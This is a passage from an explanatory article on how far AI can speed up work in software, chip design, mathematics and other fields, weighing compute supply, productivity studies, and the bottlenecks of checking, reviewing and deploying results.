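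METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic in the next year. That could be true even if compute is a weak link, because companies are still adding chips quickly. Cunningham's group cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Chips need factories, electricity and buildings, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Agents also use chips that a company could otherwise use for experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

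### Fast code and slow acceptance

In ordinary software, early experiments gave conflicting results. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant, GitHub Copilot, finished a set task in about 56% less time. METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or banned AI on 246 tasks. The 16 developers, working on projects they knew well, took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and technical workers in a May 2026 METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. However, these are the workers' own estimates, and the developers' mistake in the trial is a good reason not to take them at face value.

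AI does best when a computer can check the result. Genewein and colleagues list the example of Bun, a 500,000-line program that was converted from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In such a conversion, the old program shows what the new one should do, so a computer can run both and compare them. When people want something new, they have to decide for themselves whether it does what they meant.

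Review and installation can also hold up a finished software fix. Genewein's group mentions an AI project that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted fixes for them. If a maintainer needs an hour to review each fix, reviewing them all would take about half a year of full-time work, and the fixes protect nobody until people install them.

Chip designers face similar problems, and then wait months for fabrication. They have long used software to prove that a design has certain properties, much as in mathematics. But such a proof covers only the design code. Wang explains that it doesn't show that signals will arrive on time in the physical circuit, and that a one-line change can alter the timing across much of the chip.

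An AI system can also misread a requirement and then write tests that repeat the mistake, so that a wrong design passes every test. For example, "preserve throughput" could refer to steady traffic or to sudden bursts. Wang also warns that agents can produce more versions than engineers and checking software can handle, so that fewer changes are accepted than before.

In the 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, 75% of chip projects ran late, a baseline for future studies of AI's effect on whole projects. Some products use chips that engineers can reprogram after manufacture, so a correction can go out like a software update, without a wait for fabrication.

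The table sorts these fields, along with drugs and materials, by which steps people can do on a computer.

| Field | Producing a result | Checking it | Using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Digital | Digital, if the proof is formal | Digital for other mathematicians |
| AI research | Digital | Digital, but limited by chips and long training runs | Digital |
| Software | Digital | Partly digital, with human review | Mostly digital |
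| Cryptography | Digital | Digital for attacks, slow for security | Years to replace older methods |
| Chip design | Digital | Digital until the first chip arrives | Physical |
| Materials | Digital for predictions | Physical | Physical |
| Drugs | Digital for designs | Physical | Physical |
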